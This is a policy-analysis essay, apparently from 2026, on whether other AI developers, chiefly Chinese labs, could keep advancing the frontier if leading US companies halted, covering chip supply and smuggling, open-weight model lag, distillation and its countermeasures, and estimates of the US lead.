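China would also need new chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. The top of Epoch's range is 6%. 80,000 Hours puts American output at about 50 times China's, presumably because it counts other American designers.

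The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China made for it, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

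If American companies had stopped, however, the relevant comparison for Huawei's output would be China's existing stock of chips, not Nvidia's output. That stock was about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei is adding nearly half that amount in one year. About half of this year's chips have slower memory and are designed for one stage of running finished models, so they add less to China's ability to train new ones. Huawei could keep a Chinese project supplied, but far more slowly than the developers of today's frontier models were supplied.

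American chips have made up most of China's shortfall. 80,000 Hours projects that they will account for about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Some are legal purchases, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are meant for gaming and design, and fall just under the export limits.

Other chips are smuggled into China. To estimate how many, Epoch first totalled the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sold. Combining the two, Epoch got a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows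 how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch allowed for a detection rate from 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade statistics support the finding that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that renting is the largest channel for getting access to chips, and Epoch's smuggling estimate does not include it. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

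Renting has since become harder for Chinese companies. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting to them, Z.ai reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and data centres in the region now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The tighter rules are recent, and Chinese companies may find ways around them, as they have with earlier rules.

### Where idle chips and money would go

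A company that halted frontier development could go on serving customers with its existing models, and it might use the chips freed from training and experiments for that too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, however, and the owners would look for new customers for any chips the two companies stopped renting. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's compute.

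Cloud companies would probably find new customers in the US for the chips the leaders stopped using. Amazon says it won't be able to meet demand for computing this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours. If only OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped, the new customers could include their American rivals, and no export rule would prevent that. Google wouldn't need a contract to use the chips it already owns.

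Sending the chips to China would be harder. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. The conditions were strict on paper. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), sellers had to certify that exports would not significantly delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments to China could not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to US users. Sellers also had to identify the final users, restrict resale and block unauthorised remote access.

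A halt would make one of these conditions easier to meet and the other stricter. If American companies ordered fewer chips, a seller could more easily show that sales to China were not delaying anyone. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that the rule gave no method for judging whether a sale diverts chips from American customers, so officials would have a lot of discretion. But the cap on sales to China is half of US purchases, so it would shrink as those purchases fell. If a halt cut US purchases from 4 million of these chips to 1 million, the cap would fall from 2 million to 500,000.

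Beijing told its own companies to hold off buying H200s, and Washington said on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A halt on development wouldn't end these export controls, but Congress and the White House would have to decide whether to keep them while Nvidia was losing some of its biggest American customers.

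The Gulf states offer an easier way to get compute. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries, but the Trump administration rescinded the caps. It then agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, alongside plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to CNAS. If those chips matched the average computing power of Nvidia's 2026 chips, they would equal about 1.9 million H100s a year, more than twice Huawei's output. The chips wouldn't all go to one developer, and Washington could still block deliveries.

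Money and staff can move to a rival more easily than chips can, since chip export rules don't restrict investment or hiring. Customers have less reason to leave while the halted company still sells the best model. Bellamy complained that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. If the halt bound only the leaders, they could lose contracts once a rival released a better model. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose revenue in a slowdown, but not necessarily to Chinese laboratories.

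### Four counts

The counts below separate developers that could probably keep advancing the frontier from those that could at best match today's. The six Chinese laboratories are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi. Tencent and MiniMax might also qualify.

| Who stops | Could keep advancing | Could perhaps match today's frontier | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | 4 | 6 Chinese laboratories, 1 Gulf-backed institute | How close Meta and xAI are to the leaders |
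| OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 | The same 7 | Who would take over the freed compute |
| All US companies | None proven; 1 if China pools its compute | The same 7 | Pooling, and access to American chips |
| All US and Chinese companies | None | 1 Gulf-backed institute | Chip exports to the Gulf, and where staff go |

If one of the two leading companies stops, the other remains, along with Google, Meta and xAI. Premise 1 holds even if Meta and xAI turn out to be too far behind, because the other leading company and Google are both strong developers.

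If OpenAI and Anthropic both stop, the premise depends mainly on Google, which has its own models, data centres and income. Meta and xAI are the other two current contenders. xAI had a small share of the world's chips at the end of 2025, but its owner, SpaceX, now has the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2. Amazon and Microsoft own enough chips to become serious contenders if they used them to develop their own models. The premise would fail only if none of these five companies could reach the threshold without the two leaders.

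If every American company halted, it would be much less certain that anyone else could carry on. Each of America's technology giants has a larger stock of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so matching today's frontier looks feasible, though Chinese developers had newer American models to learn from during that period. Going beyond the frontier would probably require a national project that pooled chips now scattered among competing companies. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that Americans who fear China often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for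 useful capabilities. A pooled project is only a possibility, but it is the main reason not to conclude that no one could carry on.

If American and Chinese companies all stopped, it is not clear whether any remaining developer could keep advancing. About 18% of the compute in Epoch's data went to the rest of the world, more than to China. However, that share includes data centres in Malaysia and Singapore that Chinese companies have been renting, and no single developer controls much of it. The Institute of Foundation Models might match today's frontier if its own estimate is right. To go further, it would need large, continuing deliveries of American chips and would probably have to recruit researchers from the companies that had stopped.

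## What stays available after a halt

A developer that carried on after the leaders stopped could build on existing work. Some of the leaders' rivals publish open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and modify because the trained parameters (the weights) are public. Papers describing how to build such models remain available, and researchers who know the unpublished methods can change employers. A halted company may also keep selling its finished models.

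Published weights are the hardest of these to take back. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a company with private weights can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them and run them without the company's knowledge. Sellers could still withdraw models that are on sale, and a government could order them to.

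### How far open-weight models trail

The broadest comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts the model's score as σ(α(C − D)). The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method lets analysts compare models that never took the same test, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability.

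In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and measured how long ago the world's best model was last no better than it. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch found for 2023 to October 2025.

They counted an open-weight model as caught up unless the older model was significantly better. When they required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The choice matters because the scores are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, with a range of 148 to 159, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166.

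Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The leading companies also hold back some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

AISI tested hacking skills separately. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. It also did not claim that open-weight models would soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

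That second caution looks wise. British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. But the newsletter Interconnects ranked Kimi K3 third among the companies' best models for general performance, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open-weight family released in November, shows similar unevenness. Its developers claim their largest model approaches closed ones on tasks that require acting over many steps, but report a much wider gap in advanced scientific problem solving.

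All these lags are measured against leaders who keep improving their models. If the leaders froze their models and open-weight developers kept up their present pace, then after roughly half a year, or longer if the leaders' unreleased models count, anyone could download a model as good as the best one at the time of the halt. Open-weight developers might not keep up that pace without leaders to learn from. They might also stop publishing their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and that companies often change their minds about this.

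### Whether these models can do AI research

Downloaded models would help a remaining developer most if they could do AI research. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Each task began with a program that worked but performed poorly, and the model had two to twelve hours to improve it. A score of 0 meant no improvement, and an expert's solution earned 0.5 or 1, depending on the task.

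| Model | All 36 tasks | Seven tasks on developing AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (open-weight) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The best open-weight models were well behind Claude at developing AI, but matched or beat the other closed models. This comparison makes the open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. Several strong models, including GPT-5.4, did badly because they stopped early or ran out of time, not because they were poor programmers. Developers have since released better open-weight and closed models. The tasks also used small models and short training runs so that a system could try several ideas within the time limit.

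*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports a similar result. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 clearly improved machine-learning workflows, though slightly less than Claude and GPT models did. Such models are also cheap to use. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A developer short of money could therefore run many copies.

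Published weights also let a developer skip pre-training, the step that takes the most computing. Pre-training a new base model takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), and most projects can do it only once at full length. Trials to improve a finished base model take a few GPU-hours each, so a team can run hundreds of them. These figures come from *No Second Run* (2026), in which a newly formed team describes training a model from scratch in three months with the help of AI agents. The agents traced faults to their causes, built parts of the system that prepares the data, and generated more than 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of training material.

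The team reports that the average score on 22 benchmarks after one trillion tokens of training rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 56.8 in the main run. The team changed the data and the training recipe together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the agents. The finished model did better than some open-weight models of its size and worse than a slightly larger one from Alibaba. It was also far from the frontier. It has about 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/300 of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The project is good evidence that a new team can build a respectable model quickly with agents and published methods, but not that it can do so with open-weight agents.

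In most of these cases, people chose the problem and supplied a way to measure success. Current open-weight models could probably speed up such work for a remaining developer, but building a successor also requires deciding what to investigate. A developer that could still buy access to the halted companies' models would have better assistants than the open-weight models.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

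The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They separate two causes. Chips perform more operations per dollar, with a doubling roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better software gets more out of each operation. If i is the money spent, f_h converts it into operations and f_a converts operations into performance, then

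performance = f_a(f_h(i))

and both functions improve over time.

If software efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 100 units of compute today will need 33 in a year and 11 in two years. If chips also halve in price over those two years, the run will cost about 6% of what it does today. Developers who could not afford a capability before can then afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But a leader who still uses 100 units of compute after two years will get what would take 900 today. They call this the performance effect, and it lets the biggest spenders stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, even as old ones spread.

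A halt stops the leaders from using the performance effect, but the access effect continues for everyone else. How quickly the remaining developers catch up depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know only very roughly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025, and an overall forecast of about 20 times for the following year.

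| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Later cost of a run that costs 100 today, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 11 (0.02 to 44) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× | 2.8 (0.04 to 25) |
| Epoch AI essayist's guess | 10× | 2–50× | 1 (0.04 to 25) |
| MIRI's expectation | 20× | 2–200× | 0.25 (0.0025 to 25) |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because benchmarks go out of date before anyone can follow a long trend. The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, while the others include at least some of the later stages.

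These rates describe how fast developers catch up with capabilities others have already reached, partly by training on stronger models' outputs. A developer trying to pass the old frontier would probably progress more slowly than the rates in the table.

The rate at which methods become more efficient could make a large difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that reaching the threshold for an intelligence explosion would take 1,000 units of compute with today's methods, ten times today's largest run, and that a remaining developer has only 20. That developer then needs a fiftyfold gain in efficiency, which takes about 3.6 years if efficiency improves 3× a year and 1.7 years at 10×. If progress slows to 1.5× a year because the leaders have stopped, it takes nearly ten years.

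### How much of the progress depends on the leaders

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect a slowdown. Earlier research estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models to see how much compute each had saved. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that the others accounted for less than another factor of ten.

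They estimate that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Together these made up 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM rose from about 6-fold to 26-fold as compute grew 30-fold.

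If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as companies built larger models. A developer whose compute stays flat would miss those growing gains. However, their result is only suggestive, because they extrapolated from experiments with at most about 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³.

Discovery may also depend on scale. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. OpenAI and Google produced modern transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that guide how large to make them, and the first reasoning models. A halt that stopped these companies' large experiments would probably slow such discoveries.

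A unilateral halt would not end progress at other developers. The transformer is public and its benefits grow with compute, so a remaining developer that bought more chips would gain more from it without inventing anything. Better training data also seems to have driven much of the recent improvement, since models became more capable in a year when training compute grew little. Developers with less compute also have ideas of their own, such as DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and for training models to reason. Slower progress than in the past seems the best guess, but nobody has measured how much slower.

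### Where researchers would go

Leading companies no longer publish many of their methods. OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that year that efficiency improvements were now spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Outsiders can sometimes work out the methods themselves, though hiring someone who already knows them is quicker. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

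Researchers already move in both directions between developers with a lot of compute and those with less, including from OpenAI to Mistral. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These patterns come from a period when the leading American developers were expanding. A halted company could keep paying its staff but could no longer offer them frontier work.

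If only one American company halted, its researchers could find similar pay and equipment at a competitor nearby. If the whole country halted, they would have to go abroad, retrain or work on something else, such as safety. Going abroad could mean much worse equipment. Interconnects reports that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when its writer joked to them that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100 chips. A national halt would therefore probably send fewer researchers to rivals than a halt by a single company, unless a foreign government offered both high pay and a large supply of chips.

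Losing a few people might also matter less than it seems, because much of the knowledge belongs to groups. *No Second Run* reports that the team's hardest problems involved more than one department. In one case the training staff noticed that the model was dividing work unevenly among its parts, but the cause was an infrastructure change that had interacted with other settings, and no single department could have found it. A rival that hired one specialist would get part of that experience, while one that hired the whole group would also learn which approaches had failed and could avoid paying to repeat them.

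## How much of its lead a country would lose by slowing down

If every American company stopped, the developers most likely to continue would be Chinese. Premise 3 is that the halt would not slow them much, and premise 4 is that they would reach the threshold before the halt had served its purpose. Whether these premises are true depends on how far behind Chinese developers are now and how much of their progress comes from American work.

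### Two ways to measure the gap

The lead is usually measured as the time since the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is today. It can also be measured forwards, as the time Chinese developers will need to reach the present American level. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 drew this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The two gaps are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. The forward-looking gap is less certain because it is a forecast, but it matters more for a halt because it estimates how long followers would take to reach a frontier that had stopped moving.

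Most backward-looking estimates put the lead at six to eight months. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and IFP gave about eight in August. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Estimates of the lead can differ by several months depending on the test. scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.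 The private figure is probably the better guide here, because research consists largely of problems that nobody has published in advance.

These estimates also leave out the models that American companies have not released. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for them, because Chinese laboratories tend to release their own models quickly. Adding those two months to the gap on private tests gives a lead of roughly 10 to 12 months in mid-2026, though outsiders cannot check what either side has yet to release.

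Forward-looking estimates of the lead are longer than backward-looking ones. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch's index, compared with about 155.5 for Kimi K3. If the trend for the leading Chinese models as a group continues, they would match Mythos's score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai each give a lag of a little under nine months, with a range across the two of 6.6 to 12.5 months. These projections assume that Chinese developers will keep getting as much help as they have had.

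### How drafting works

Much of that help comes through drafting, and the best-documented form of drafting is distillation. The follower sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The follower can then skip much of the reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked.

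Skipping that work saves more compute than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. A model already near the frontier would presumably gain less from training on the outputs of a slightly better rival. IFP adds that a model much smaller than the one it is trained to imitate also gains less, so a shortage of chips limits what a developer can get from distillation.

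Chinese companies appear to distil on a very large scale. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. But the number of messages is a poor measure of how much a company benefits. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that developers mostly use other companies' models for routine work such as cleaning up existing data, and judges that the campaigns Anthropic had reported had very mixed effects.

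Followers also need to run fewer experiments. Once an American laboratory has shown that a method for using compute more efficiently works, others can adopt it without testing the alternatives that failed. They can also save money by waiting to buy training data and reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), because vendors charge the leaders a premium and often sell to everyone else far more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk also lists blog posts, conversations at parties and espionage as ways that followers learn from leaders.

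Copying a method still takes time. Epoch AI notes that even a company that immediately knew how to reproduce a closed model's innovations would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

Stealing a model's weights could wipe out the lead at once. According to IFP, well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights, and AI companies cannot stop them. A thief could also take a model that the company has never released. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, a summary of research by Forethought, that nobody can rely on the American lead until AI companies secure their weights and secrets, and that slower development would give them time to do so.

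### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how far behind China would be without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the institute started with the compute of the top American laboratories, which is about 16 times that of the Chinese ones. Based on the historical relationship between compute and capability, this should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The institute then used the scarce published evidence on distillation, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the observed gap.

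80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That fits a simple rule in which every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. If a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, then

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

If China had four times as many chips, its disadvantage would shrink from 16:1 to 4:1, and the predicted lead over China would shrink from 13 months to 6.5 months.

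The answer is very sensitive to the ratio. Forethought's comparison of one leading laboratory from each country gives a ratio of 3.5 to 1, and the same rule then predicts a lead of 5.9 months. That is close to the observed gap, so there would be almost no difference left for distillation to explain. This smaller ratio is arguably the right one because a single laboratory trains each frontier model, although American laboratories also learn from one another.

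Even if 16 to 1 is right, the match between prediction and observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because cheaper data, stolen methods or Chinese engineers' own inventions could explain the missing months just as well. In its August report, IFP put the gain from countering distillation at about seven months, but it took that figure from a US industry estimate. American companies want their government to act against distillation, so they have a reason to favor a high number.

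Other estimates are similar, though they may share the same weaknesses. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens China's lag by slightly more than 6.5 months, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

### The case that Chinese progress is original

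Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that distillation does not fully explain China's progress, and pointed to genuine innovations by Chinese laboratories. But he put their best models several months or more behind. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's outputs give another model a good start at reasoning, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not slow it substantially. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

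Independent Chinese start-ups probably need distillation more than large Chinese technology companies do. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, start-ups distill because they lack the data that large companies get from their other products, so cutting off distillation would hurt the large companies much less. The article supported this by noting that Anthropic had not publicly accused any large company of distillation, but Anthropic has since named Alibaba. ByteDance's ban on training on other companies' models is better evidence that a large company can manage without distillation.

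Developments in late 2026 provide a partial test. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation, which makes failed attempts expensive.

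Z.ai has since missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. These delays suggest that Chinese progress owes a fair amount to distillation, though the evidence comes from a few anonymous sources.

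The effect on later models will be hard to isolate, because the US also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad from 19 November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that anti-distillation measures would probably be felt sooner, because they affect the post-training of intermediate models, while limits on computing would greatly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to nine months.

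The safeguards may not last, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around them. Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

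Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer can see each action, even if the reasoning is hidden, and can check whether the code works. ChinaTalk finds that coding is where China has benefited most from following the US and has come closest to catching up. Coding is also the skill that matters most for an intelligence explosion, because AI research is mostly software work.

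The evidence supports a contribution of some months from American work, but not a figure as precise as 6.5 months. If the safeguards hold, they will lengthen the American lead, which makes premise 4 less likely to be true. But Chinese developers who had learned to manage without American models would lose less when a later halt stopped those models from improving, which makes premise 3 more likely to be true.

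### Slowing down without stopping

ChinaTalk examines two ways the US might slow AI without a halt. One is to limit the inputs to development, for instance by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the US would lose part of its lead this way but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. By the rule above, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would eventually lose about three months of their lead. Giving up three quarters would lose them 6.5 months, nearly all of the lead that outsiders can see.

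Parrack reaches a more optimistic conclusion by looking at the speed of research. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but some work has to happen in sequence, so speed rises more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This implies that speed grows roughly as the square root of compute, since √3.5 is 1.87. If the US laboratory halved its research compute, it would still have 1.75 times as much as its counterpart and work about 1.3 times as fast. It could give up about 70% of its compute before losing its speed advantage.

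No one has observed the US lead growing nearly as fast as these figures predict, so they don't settle whether the US could pace its development and still pull further ahead. A laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain nearly 11 months on it every year, but the measured gap has averaged seven months since 2023. Chinese developers have most likely kept up by copying American work. An American laboratory that paced its development would still give them something to copy, so its lead could shrink even while its research remained faster than theirs.

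Parrack's result also depends on Chinese compute staying divided among several companies. A national project that pooled most of China's chips might be about as large as a leading American laboratory, and the two would then start at equal speed. If the American laboratory halved its research compute, it would slow to about 0.7 times the Chinese speed and lose about 3.5 months of its lead each year, so a seven-month lead would last two years.

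Parrack gives other reasons to think that pacing would do the US little harm. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little or no time overall. Even if Chinese models caught up, the US could run about nine times as much AI as China for its economy and armed forces. This advantage is a serious answer to worries about national power, but it doesn't affect who would be first to cause an intelligence explosion.

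In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American labs wait longer to release their models but continue internal development at full speed. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it immediately, and a Chinese lab matches it in August. If the American lab instead holds the model back until July, a Chinese lab that depends entirely on released models won't match it until the following February, and the true gap grows from seven months to 13. A Chinese lab that doesn't depend on American releases will still finish in August, only a month after the public sees the American model. The US will then appear to have lost most of its lead, although the true gap is still seven months. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

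### What a full halt would do

Unlike a leader that only slows down, one that halts stops improving its models. If its existing models stay on sale, Chinese developers can keep learning from them until they catch up, but after that they have to advance on their own. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each American model they distil, so withdrawing the models later would not undo what they had already learned.

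How long the delay lasts depends on how fast Chinese developers would move once they were in front. Suppose they need nine months to reach the level at which American developers stopped, in line with scaling01's central estimates for Moonshot and Z.ai. The table shows what would happen if they then progressed as fast as American developers do now, or 1.9 times more slowly, as Parrack's figures would suggest. Nobody knows how far away the threshold is, so the table uses three distances, measured in months of progress at the present American speed.

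| Distance from the frozen frontier to the threshold | US arrives if it does not halt | China arrives after a US halt, at American speed | China arrives after a US halt, 1.9 times more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 21 months | 32 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 33 months | 55 months |

If Chinese developers can progress as fast in the lead as American ones, the halt gains nine months whatever the distance. If they are slower, it gains about 12 months in the top row, 20 in the middle and 31 at the bottom. People who treat the present gap as the most a halt could gain assume that a follower can take over the lead without losing speed, which Chinese developers have not yet had to do.

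The table leaves out several things that could shorten the delay. AI systems may speed up research as they improve, a foreign government may invest heavily to take advantage, and spies may steal an unreleased model that is better than anything on sale. But withdrawing the best models from sale or tightening limits on chips would lengthen the first nine months.

Premise 3 may therefore be true in the first months of an American halt, while there is still something to copy, but it is probably false afterwards. Whether premise 4 is true depends on the aim of the halt. In this example, a six-month halt for safety research would end before Chinese developers even reached the level at which American developers had stopped. A halt meant to permanently prevent an intelligence explosion fails in every row of the table.

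### How long a pause the lead allows

In his September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Otherwise, he writes in the passage that Qian quotes, Chinese projects that are not slowing down "will pull ahead". This limit is correct if Chinese developers would progress at the same speed whatever the Americans did, but too strict if following American work speeds them up. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If that were exactly right, the US could slow down as much as it liked without losing its lead. But the comparison overstates Chinese laboratories' dependence, because they also invent things themselves.

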